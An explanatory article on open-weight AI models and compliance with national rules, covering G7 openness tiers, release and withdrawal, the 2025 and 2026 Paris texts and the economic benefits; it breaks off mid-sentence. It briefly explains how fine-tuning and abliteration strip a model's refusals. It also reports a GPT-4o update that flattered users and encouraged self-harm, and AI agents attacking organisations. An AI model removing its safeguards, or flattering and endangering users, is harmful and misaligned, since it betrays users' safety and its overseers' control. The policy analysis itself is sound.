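# Open-weight AI models and compliance with national rules

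## What an open-weight release is

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. In 2025 such models made up more than half of the commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build), according to *AI openness*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Governments want both the benefits of open-weight models and compliance with national law. Two international statements signed in Paris, in February 2025 and November 2026, include both aims. Whether a developer can achieve both depends first on what changes when the weights become public.

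### Weights, hosting and fine-tuning

To run a language model, software turns the user's text into numbers and combines them with the model's weights through many layers of multiplication and addition. This produces a score for every word fragment that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights in tiny steps, over an enormous body of text, until the predictions are good. Training is the expensive part. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of scientists. Training produces a set of files, and anyone who has the files can copy them perfectly.

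With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers send requests through a chatbot or an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) and receive answers but not the weights. Some hosts let customers retrain the model to a degree, but the retraining still happens on the host's machines.

With a downloaded model, no request passes through the developer. The user runs the files on their own machine or a rented one, offline if they like, so sensitive data can stay on site. Users sometimes also value the developer's inability to block their requests. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the company that runs the main public repository of AI models, was studying a break-in by an autonomous AI agent, and the guardrails of commercial models blocked its requests for help. Its staff used Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2 instead (SiliconANGLE, *Hugging Face uses open-weights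 Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker*, 2026).

Someone who has a model's files may still be unable to use them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify. Smaller ones run on relatively inexpensive hardware.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. Anyone who holds the weights can use software to adjust them towards the answers they want, then save the result as a new set of files. This takes a tiny fraction of the effort of the original training, because the model already has its general abilities and only its behaviour needs to change. A hospital group can use fine-tuning to teach a general model the language of medical notes, and someone else can use it to make the model stop refusing harmful requests, since a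 trained refusal is only a pattern in the weights. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also accidentally weaken a model's safety training, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that standard tests often miss this.

### Four tiers of openness

People often call all of these models "open source", which is usually wrong. By a fairly settled definition, open-source software has public source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. An AI model has more parts than a program, and a developer can publish some and keep others private. On 29 May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, tried to clarify the terms with their *Vision on AI Openness* (2026). It sorts models that people can download free of charge into four tiers.

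| G7 tier | Weights and deployment code | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Yes | Yes | Yes, in full | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, except where sharing is legally or technically impossible; then a detailed description | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Yes | Not required | Not required | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Yes | Not required | Not required | Restricts use, for example by purpose, country or commercial status |

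Deployment code is the software needed to run the model, and training code is the software the developer used to make it. The G7 defines an open source licence as one that permits use, inspection, modification and redistribution without restrictions.

The treatment of training data is a compromise in a long-running disagreement. Some argue that a release without the data should not be called open, because nobody can rebuild the model independently. Others answer that the datasets are huge and their licensing is complicated. The Open Source Initiative (2026), which maintains the standard definition of open source software, published its own definition for AI in 2024 and spent three months helping to draft the G7 text. By its account, the ministers broadly followed that definition but narrowed the grounds for withholding data.

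In *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, the software industry analyst firm RedMonk applied the tiers to 68 prominent models and found that none qualified as open source. It classed 28 as closed, 20 as Open Weights and 20 as Weights Available. DeepSeek arguably came closest to open source, having published some of its training code but not the full pipeline. Some models do have public weights, code and data, such as OLMo from the research institute AI2 and Pythia from the group EleutherAI, but RedMonk left them out because they could not compete with the models in its sample.

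So a buyer or an official learns very little from the word "open" alone. A company might build a product on an "open" model and then find that the licence bars commercial use. A public body might choose one so that it can check what went into it, then find no account of the training data. The G7 ministers therefore ask that anyone who describes a model as open at least state which components are available and under what restrictions. Their text is not binding, but accurate labelling still matters for a lawful release because EU law, for one, has its own test of what counts as an open licence.

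Most writers use "open-weight" more loosely than the G7 does, for any model whose weights the public can download, whatever the licence. The looser sense is better for discussing who controls a model, because the model will still run even for uses the licence forbids.

### Who acts after a release

Once the weights are public, other people and firms do much of the work that a hosting company would do itself. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) maps these people and firms. It followed a workshop that the nonprofit Partnership on AI held with the code repository GitHub. Readers can use its examples to follow a single model along the chain.

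Meta, the developer, trains Llama and publishes the weights. A repository such as Hugging Face stores the files and makes them easy to find. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face held more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025. A downstream modifier fine-tunes the model for its own purpose, as the makers of Meditron did when they adapted Llama to medicine. A cloud host such as Amazon or Google rents out machines to run the model, or offers the model ready to use. A business deployer, such as a firm that sells software to clinics, builds the modified model into a product. The user may be a doctor or a patient, and may never learn which model the product uses.

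Real chains are more complicated, because a modifier can upload its version to the repository, where another modifier can build on it. Tse and colleagues note that these re-uploaded derivatives do not reliably keep the original's use restrictions. Some firms, such as Google and Amazon, both develop and host models, while Meta only develops them. A repository can monitor how visitors use a model if they run it on the repository's own site, much as an application developer can, but not if they only download the files.

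Each of these actors can limit harm in a different way. To limit fake sexual images of real people, for instance, a developer can screen its training data, a modifier can add filters, a repository can remove models tailored to making such images, and a social network can stop the images from spreading. With a hosted model, one company may control most of these measures. Srikumar and colleagues observe that this makes accountability simpler but concentrates control and reduces outside visibility. Open-weight supply chains also often cross borders, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such long chains make it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm.

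### One model, released two ways

Suppose a company releases a language model both as a paid service on its own servers and as a download from a repository. Some months later, a regulator asks the company to identify the person who used the model to write a batch of fraudulent emails, block that use for everyone, fix a fault that makes the model give wrong drug doses, and withdraw the model.

| The regulator's request | Hosted service | Downloaded copies |
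|---|---|---|
| Identify a user | Yes, if the company checks identities and keeps logs | No; the company cannot see who runs a copy or what they ask of it |
| Block a use | Largely, with filters and account closures | No; the company can forbid the use in its licence and supply a filter, but users can switch the filter off |
| Repair a fault | Yes, for every customer at once | Only for people who choose to install the corrected version |
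| Withdraw the model | Yes | No; the company can stop its own distribution, but existing copies keep working |

Hosting a model gives its developer only imperfect control. If the fraudster worked through another firm's application, the developer may see only that firm's account. Users find ways around filters, and Tse and colleagues concede that customers can override a hosted model's guardrails where the host sells fine-tuning as a service. But the host can still respond to what it finds. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the host's options as monitoring usage, limiting request rates, detecting unusual activity, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. A developer can do none of these things with a copy that someone has downloaded.

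When a fraudster uses a downloaded copy, the regulator's best chance of finding them is through someone other than the developer, such as a cloud host that knows its customers or a business deployer that knows its users. Tse and colleagues regard identity checks and monitoring by distribution platforms and deployers as the main remaining means of control. A person who runs the model on a home computer escapes those checks too. Licence terms are a weak substitute for a block. Meta's licence prohibited military use of Llama, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted it.

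In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that had more than three million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when they wrote. If gpt-oss-120b had had the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version and urged people to switch, but each model that others had already built on the faulty version would have needed a separate repair.

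The two forms differ most when a developer tries to withdraw a model, which Microsoft has done at least twice. In 2024 its researchers published a language model, WizardLM 2, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. Several people had already downloaded it and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. The second case is Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), a family of speech models that can read a script aloud in several voices. In early September 2025, less than two weeks after the release, Microsoft removed the text-to-speech code from its project page, saying that people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. It also took down the weights of the largest version.

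By the time Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice, a member of the public had uploaded a complete copy. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* page, an unofficial mirror, offers those weights for download as ten files totalling 17.6 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick. Volunteers restored the missing code. The mirror's operators also hold that the permissive licence Microsoft first attached still applies, and that people may therefore still legally use the model.

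Delisting a model from a repository makes casual misuse harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends also offering a safer replacement, so that the original falls out of use sooner. Neither step recalls copies that people have already downloaded, so a developer who keeps a model hosted can release its weights later but cannot undo that release.

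### Rules that presuppose control

Most national rules on AI are written for a company that can still do what the regulator asks after releasing a model. For example, California's law on advanced models and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models both include duties to report serious incidents, but a developer can report only the incidents it hears about. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor misuse after an open release, and instead emphasizes safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to downstream users.

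The industry's own safety procedures rest on the same assumption. When Tse and colleagues adapted an existing risk management framework to open weights, they found that many of its protocols relied on the developer being able to gate access, monitor use or roll back a release. Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models itself, co-wrote the assessment, so it is hard to dismiss as a closed rival's complaint. Tse and colleagues leave open who should answer when somebody modifies a released model to do harm. A government can address its order to the developer, who can no longer carry it out, or to the people who hold copies, whom it may be unable to find and who may live under another country's law.

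## What the Paris texts of 2025 and 2026 say

The Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (the 2025 Paris Statement) came out of the AI Action Summit, which France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Heads of government and company chiefs signed the 2026 Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, also known as the Paris Call, on 9 November 2026. Both texts are voluntary. The 2025 Statement's only passage on open models and compliance is eleven words long, so developers and officials who want to honour it need to do some work to interpret it.

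### The clause of 2025

The copy that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published begins with three principles on which the signatories ground their actions: science, solutions and policy standards. The standards should follow "international frameworks". The part on solutions reads "solutions - focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks", with the apostrophe missing after "countries". MLex's *Global 'sustainable, inclusive AI' declaration signed by China* (2025), a news report of the same day, has "countries' frameworks".

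The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) does not define "open" or "frameworks". A model whose licence bars commercial use might or might not count as open, and a framework might be a binding law or a ministry's guidance. In the copy that the Élysée, the French president's office, released on the day, a footnote limits the whole text to civil uses of AI.

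Grammatically, four different things could have to comply.

| What must comply | Who would have to act | Effect on an open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer, before publication | The developer can test and document the model, but cannot answer for every modified copy |
| The release | The developer and the repository, at publication | A country could set conditions on publishing weights, or forbid it |
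| The use | Whoever runs the model or builds on it | Each user follows local law, and the developer cannot check |
| The signatories' own support for open models | Governments | A government promotes open models as far as its law allows, and developers owe nothing new |

The last reading fits best because the sentence's subject is "our actions", meaning the signatories' actions. On that reading, the clause describes what governments will favour and limits how they do it. Most people would probably arrive at the first reading, since "in compliance" is right next to "models" and nothing else in the Statement rules it out. The choice has limited importance because, on every reading, the duties come from whatever framework a country already has, and the clause adds none.

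The clause also leaves open whose rules apply when, for example, a company in Paris publishes weights on an American repository and a clinic in Nairobi downloads them. Probably each country applies its own framework to what happens within its reach, so the Paris company may face several sets of rules for a single set of files. The sentence just before the clause supports this reading, since in it the signatories invoke the principle "that countries must have ownership of their transition strategies". If "countries" meant all countries at once, the strictest rule anywhere would govern every open release, because people can download the files from almost anywhere. China and Germany both signed, and they are unlikely to have meant to give each other that power.

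For policy standards, the signatories used a different term, "international frameworks". They later acknowledge several, including resolutions of the UN General Assembly, the Global Digital Compact (a UN agreement on digital cooperation), UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and the work of the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20. States apparently plan to converge on standards while each keeps its own law on open models.

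The wording is too loose to make that certain. The phrase "in line with international frameworks" follows a comma, so it could apply to all three principles, and open models would then have to fit both national and international frameworks. One of the Statement's priorities is also that AI should be open and safe "taking into account international frameworks for all", which ties openness to international frameworks. The EU appears among the international efforts, although its AI law binds its member states directly.

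### Where the words came from

The three principles predate the clause. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the French organisers presented "science, solutions and standards" as three public goods, under the heading of trust in AI. The first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in 2023, had started work on the science. The organisers wrote that it was now time to develop "open, universally accessible technical solutions" and common standards for safety and security. "Solutions" here seems to mean tools that make AI trustworthy. In the Statement, it means open AI models, and the Statement adds a condition about compliance that is not in the press kit.

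That change had happened by 30 January 2025. A draft of that date, which the newsletter Transformer obtained and printed (*Leaked*), already has the clause word for word. According to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European Commission presented drafts to the member states on 14, 21 and 31 January, invited written comments and revised the text in response. Comments at the first two meetings could have led to the clause, but the third meeting was too late.

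The clause then stayed in the text while other passages changed. *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) compared an early draft with the final text. The draft included a promise of "clear monitoring" of the safety commitments that companies and governments made at previous summits. In the final text, the signatories merely "note" those commitments, and a reference to the network of AI safety institutes is gone. An earlier report, *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025), described the negotiators as scaling back on human rights, job protections and global governance.

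The 7 February draft, in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), contains a sentence about mapping AI governance that is missing from both the leaked January draft and the final Statement, so several versions were evidently circulating at once.

None of these documents identifies who proposed the condition about countries' frameworks, or why. An EU government might have wanted to protect the AI Act, whose first provisions had begun to apply on 2 February, or China might have wanted to protect its own controls. Both explanations are plausible, and nothing in the record favors either.

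### Why the signatories favoured open models

The Statement never gives reasons for its clause on openness, but the signatories' priorities suggest some. These include narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration and helping developing countries build AI capacity, and open models could serve all three. A country that cannot afford to train a large model can download one and adapt it to its own languages, and a company that has published its weights cannot cut off people who hold copies. The signatories also announced a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator" to support shared public resources such as data, models and computing power. The Statement contains no evidence of how far open models deliver these benefits.

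France had pursued these aims for some time. Its press kit warns that a small circle of private companies could take most of the gains from AI and leave other countries with no leverage over a critical technology. It also praises the country's "unique open source ecosystem" and names Mistral AI and Hugging Face, so the policy suited French industry too. Outside AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), France had treated open-source software and shared digital resources as part of French and European sovereignty for at least a decade. However, the organisers described the platform's future products as "open access or controlled access depending on resources", so they did not expect everything to be downloadable.

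In his summit speech, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said, "We must develop open-source systems that enhance trust and transparency," and called for governments to "democratize technology", according to Hersey's report. India had its own open-source projects and was selling government technology abroad. According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), Modi also warned that the global South could fall behind.

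China's reasons are harder to document. Hersey lists it with India as a supporter of open-source AI, and eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* reports that it promoted collaboration and shared advances in Paris. China had an open-weight model of its own to promote, DeepSeek's R1. The company had released the weights under a permissive licence on 20 January, and the release had shaken the share price of the chip maker Nvidia. OpenUK's *AI Action Summit* (2025), from a British association for open technology, describes how much this changed the conversation. It repeats a story that speakers at Bletchley Park said "open source" only twice, while in Paris the words came up in every discussion. The leaked draft with the finished clause dates from ten days after R1's release, but the French interest in openness was much older, and there is no evidence that DeepSeek changed the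 wording.

The condition about compliance probably also follows from the text's principle that each country owns its strategy, since no country can then promise its neighbours that it will let every open model in. The clause allowed governments with strict AI rules, with no AI rules and with controls on what chatbots may say to sign the same sentence. This explanation is an inference from the wording and the list of signatories. By accepting different national rules for open models, the clause is slightly at odds with the press kit, where the organisers complain that such differences penalise smaller companies because they are less able to deal with several legal systems.

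### Who signed in 2025, and who refused

Counts of the signatories vary between 58 and 64, mostly because people count different things. The list on the Prime Minister of Canada's site has 58 countries, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Élysée's list of 11 February also has 58 country entries, but it lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. It also names 15 organisations, including the UN, the OECD, the Partnership on AI and Hugging Face. Hugging Face is the only one whose main business is distributing open models. All EU governments approved the Commission's endorsement of the Statement. The Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025) records one reservation, from Italy, which wanted more details before deciding whether to join the public-interest platform.

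The United Kingdom and the United States did not sign the declaration. A British spokesperson said the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The spokesperson added that Britain agreed with much of the declaration, and it did sign other summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. Reuters carried another British comment that the country would only sign initiatives in its national interest.

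The US government gave no immediate reason. Vice President JD Vance argued in his summit speech that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He wanted international rules that foster AI rather than strangle it (VOV World, 2025), and he asked Europeans to be more optimistic about the technology. He singled out two EU laws, on online platforms and on data protection, and said the data protection law made selling in Europe so complicated that many smaller companies gave up. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, adds that the Americans reportedly disliked the Statement's emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. President Macron replied that AI needed rules and a "framework of trust". None of the reported British or American objections concerned open models.

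Some critics thought the Statement was too weak to be worth refusing. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes". At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments had agreed to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to develop proposals in time for Paris. The Statement has no thresholds and no plan for setting them. This is a gap for open-weight models, because a threshold would have given developers some idea of when to hold a release back. eTrade for all published a defence of the outcome, which conceded that the Statement was modest but counted the summit as a success for its attention to sovereignty, inclusion and open-source models.

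### The Paris Charter and Current AI

A smaller group of countries went further on the same day. Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland, but not China, endorsed the *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*. The full text is on the blog ozardiplo (2025).

The Charter states the ten governments' reasons for openness, which the Statement only implies. It says that openness drives scientific progress, stimulates innovation and enables competition. It also notes that openness currently depends on a few actors who have chosen to open their models in part. Those actors could presumably stop. The governments want a sturdier ecosystem, with its own standards, tools and good practice, to support open models.

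The Charter also covers compliance, more specifically than the Statement does. New ways of sharing data must respect privacy and data protection "in line with national and international frameworks". Accountability at every stage of design, development and deployment relies on enforcing existing national and international frameworks. The ten governments thus avoid the Statement's split between national rules for models and international rules for standards, but they do not settle who is accountable after someone modifies a downloaded model.

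The endorsing countries committed themselves to the Charter's values and agreed to identify their contributions by 30 June 2025. At the summit, the initiative they backed became a foundation called Current AI. OpenUK reports that it began with €400 million and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years for shared data collections and ethical AI. According to The Innovator, it prioritizes open-source principles. Another project from the summit, ROOST, received $30 million to build open-source safety tools. This funding probably did more for open AI in practice than anything else agreed in Paris that February, and no government had to change a law to provide it.

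### The 2026 Declaration

Attitudes to AI risk had changed by November 2026. Shortly before the 2025 summit, its chief organiser, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed catastrophic risks from AI as "science fiction", according to Transformer. Since then, AI agents had tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully, according to Scott (2026) in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. In September 2026 the leaders of more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI. France did not sign the call, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, Macron gathered about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to agree a text of his own.

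The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) deals with "frontier models", the most advanced ones, but does not define the term. The signatories make three broad commitments. First, they will build a common framework for testing models and managing their risks, publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, and set up a public repository for methods and findings. Second, they accept that everyone in the AI ecosystem has responsibilities that depend on their role. This commitment contains the passages that matter most for open weights. Third, they will share information about serious incidents.

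The signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". The standards are to apply across a model's lifecycle, with oversight by the authorities and evaluation by independent third parties. This commitment is much firmer than the 2025 clause. It also partly answers the earlier question of whose rules count, because a national authority must back the standards. That authority can write its own standard or recognise one from elsewhere, so common international standards can apply through national law.

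If a country's authority has neither written nor recognised a standard, there is nothing to comply with. Nobody has defined when the lifecycle of an open-weight model ends, either. A careful developer can comply if the lifecycle ends for the developer at publication, but no developer of open weights could guarantee strict compliance if it continues for as long as anyone runs a copy. The Declaration's reference to each actor's role suggests a sensible answer, that the developer is responsible for the model it released and a downstream modifier is responsible for the changes, but the Declaration does not state this explicitly.

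**Shutdown.** Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down "model operations within their control", including during training and internal use. The phrase "within their control" excludes copies of open weights that people have downloaded. Mistral, for example, has promised to be able to halt a training run or its hosted service, but not those copies. Without the phrase, a developer that publishes weights could hardly have signed in good faith. There is no record of whether the drafters included it for that reason.

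The clause on removing safeguards is the most direct treatment of open weights in either text. Developers "acknowledge the risk" that people will remove or circumvent safeguards, and they name abliteration as an example. They also agree that it is important to deal with this risk "while preserving the benefits of open-weight development for research ...". Abliteration is a way to remove a model's tendency to refuse. Someone with the weights finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce it. This needs little or no further training. Circumvention is broader and includes prompts that trick a model into answering, which also work on hosted models.

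In this clause, developers only "acknowledge" a risk and the importance of dealing with it, whereas in the preceding paragraph they "commit" to disclosing risks and building shutdown mechanisms. They do not promise to make safeguards harder to remove, to test whether the safeguards survive tampering, or to withhold a model that fails such a test. The clause also does not cover the person who removes the safeguards or the repository that hosts the resulting model. Because it appears in the list for developers of frontier models, governments do not formally acknowledge anything about open weights.

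Governments recognise a need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". This is directly relevant to open-weight models, whose supply chains often cross borders.

### The 2026 signatories and their critics

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and several civil society organisations. The Dutch government's page of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine countries. It omits Sakana AI without explanation, leaving nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

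The wording also changed slightly. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy does not. The Canadian page describes the Declaration as open to new endorsements, so anyone relying on a particular signature should check the Élysée's current list.

Britain signed the new text after refusing to sign the 2025 Statement because it was vague about governance and national security. The new text explicitly covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which may be why Britain signed it. Only six of the nine countries signed both texts. India and China, two of the strongest supporters of openness in 2025, did not sign the new one.

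Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but that his government, Google and Meta did not sign. The gaps are serious for open weights. Several signatories publish weights, including Mistral, OpenAI and Microsoft, but Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which together make many of the best-known open-weight models, have not acknowledged even the risk.

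CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the Declaration has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc's report also points to the absence of shared limits on risk. In an earlier essay, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, CeSIA argued that companies and governments eventually abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles. It wants an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to set common red lines and verify that countries respect them.

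Macron's account comes closest to a defence, though he posted it on the day of the meeting, before the criticism appeared. He wrote that everyone had made commitments on independent, public evaluation of risks, on sharing alerts after serious incidents and on the responsibility of developers. This does not really answer CeSIA's complaint, which is about what happens when somebody breaks a commitment. Scott also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the pledges.

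CeSIA has the stronger argument, at least on open weights. Signatories can tighten vague commitments on a hosted model after something goes wrong, but an open release is permanent, so any limit governments agree on afterwards comes too late for that model. But the Declaration has few signatories, and some of them would probably not have signed if it had included a red line strict enough to satisfy CeSIA.

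### The two texts compared

| Point | 2025 Paris Statement | 2026 Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "Open AI models", for civil use | "Frontier models", open or closed |
| Signatories | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; the first list also had other organisations | Nine countries and nine companies as of 10 November 2026 |
| Attitude to openness | A focus of the signatories' actions | A source of benefits to preserve while dealing with a risk |
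| Rules to follow | "Countries frameworks" | Safety standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Who must comply | Unclear | All signatories, according to their role |
| Removal of safeguards | No mention | Developers acknowledge the risk |
| Shutting a model down | No mention | Developers commit to it for operations within their control |
| Penalties or inspections | None | No penalties; supports national oversight and independent evaluation, but creates no inspectorate |

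The reason for attaching rules to openness changed between the two texts. In 2025 the condition mainly protected each country's right to make its own rules, and the signatories showed no concern about what people might do to a model after downloading it. In 2026 the concern was that somebody would strip out the safeguards, and the developers put it on record. The two positions are compatible, because a country can encourage open models, insist on its own safety standards and ask developers to make safeguards last. Whether developers can make them last is a technical question that diplomats could not settle.

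Neither text requires governments to allow or forbid the open release of any model. A developer who signed the 2026 Declaration has not promised to publish weights, to pass a particular test before publishing them or to track down copies afterwards. Before endorsing the 2025 Statement, the European Commission classed it as a "non-binding instrument". The 2026 Declaration uses stronger verbs but does not set up a court, inspectors or fines. If a company in a signatory country publishes weights in breach of that country's law, the national regulator can act under that law, whether or not the company signed either text.

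## Weighing the benefits of open models for a country

Supporters of open-weight models promise governments lower costs, models that suit local needs, more competition, better access for researchers and less dependence on foreign suppliers. To test any of these promises, a government has to compare an open-weight model with whatever it would use otherwise, which is usually a hosted model from an American company.

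### Cost and growth

The main official evidence on cost is the OECD's *Benefits of AI openness*, a discussion paper that France requested for its 2026 G7 presidency. According to Digital Watch Observatory's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*, the OECD found that open models reach about 90% of closed models' performance at launch, often at a much lower price.

The saving depends on how heavily an organisation uses the model. UkrINTEI's *ОЕСР*, a Ukrainian summary of the paper, explains that hosted models remain cheaper for small workloads because they are easy to set up and need little upfront investment. At large scale, an organisation can save a lot by running an open model on its own or rented chips. The OECD therefore expects the gains to go to organisations with enough size, skill and equipment.

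Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a ministry pays €30,000 a month for the machines and staff to run an open model, however much it uses them, while a hosted model costs €3 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The two options cost the same at 10 billion tokens a month. Below that, the open model costs more, even though it is free to download. If the hosted price falls by 80% and the cost of running the open model stays the same, the break-even point rises to 50 billion tokens a month.

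The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. But it also warns that AI agents use far more tokens per task, so an organisation's total bill can rise even as the unit price falls. A ministry should therefore recalculate the total cost using its own token volumes before each contract.

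Surveys add little to this. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* reports that two-thirds of organisations say open-source AI is cheaper to deploy. This shows only what organisations believe, and the Foundation has an interest in the answer because it houses open-source AI projects.

The claim about economic growth is weaker. The OECD compared 33 countries and found a positive and statistically significant relationship between growth and open-source AI activity, measured by contributions to GitHub. But a country with a thriving technology industry would probably have both more contributions and more growth. The measure also counts the code that people publish, not the models that hospitals or tax offices download, so a country that relied on open models but wrote little code would score low. The G7 ministers nevertheless cited the paper when they stated that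 open-weight models can benefit GDP. The paper does not cover risks, so a government that relies on it alone cannot weigh them against the benefits.

### Competition

Competition among model developers has grown. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. It also tracks which developers offer the best quality at a given price, measuring quality by benchmark scores and price by what cloud services charge per token. Over three years, the number of developers in this group rose from two to eight, and a model typically stays among the best for its price for only a few months.

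The OECD gives open-source development some of the credit because it lowers the cost of entry and puts pressure on established firms' prices. The figures cover open and closed models together, so they cannot show how large this effect is. The mechanism is still plausible, because several hosts can offer the same downloaded model and so have to compete on price and service. A government can check this by asking for quotes. The licence can limit this competition. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, points out that large hosting businesses must negotiate a separate agreement with the Chinese company Moonshot AI before offering its Kimi K3.

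Open weights do much less for competition in chips and cloud services, because developers that release them and anyone who runs them at scale still have to buy or rent computing power. In 2023 three companies held 74% of the global cloud market, and Nvidia held 90% of the market for GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025. The market shares are three years old, and the OECD cautions that concentration alone does not prove harm to competition.

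### Local adaptation and research

Adaptation matters most where hosted models handle a language badly. According to the OECD, most models still do not support many languages, and they perform significantly worse in the ones they do support than in English. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model on local text without sending the data abroad. Lawfare reports that in June 2026 Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model it had built on Alibaba's Qwen. According to Sharma, Southeast Asia's main regional models use both American and Chinese base models.

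These cases show that public bodies can fine-tune open models, but not that the result performs better than a good hosted model with local documents in its instructions. To find out, a government would have to give both models the same tasks and have native speakers mark the answers. It should also budget for repeating the fine-tuning whenever it moves to a newer base model.

The argument that open weights help research is based more on how research works than on measured results. Researchers who have the weights can record a model's internal activity and alter one part to see what changes. Other teams can repeat the experiment on identical files, whereas a hosted model may change or disappear during a study. But most open releases do not include the training data, so researchers cannot trace what a model learned from.

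The largest models are also too big for most laboratories. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. At one byte per parameter, the files would take up 2.8 terabytes, many times the memory of a single AI chip. A country that wants its universities to study such a model would have to pay for shared computing as well.

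### The export directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5:21pm Washington time, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was running a script that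 sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came just before 10pm, about four and a half hours after the order.

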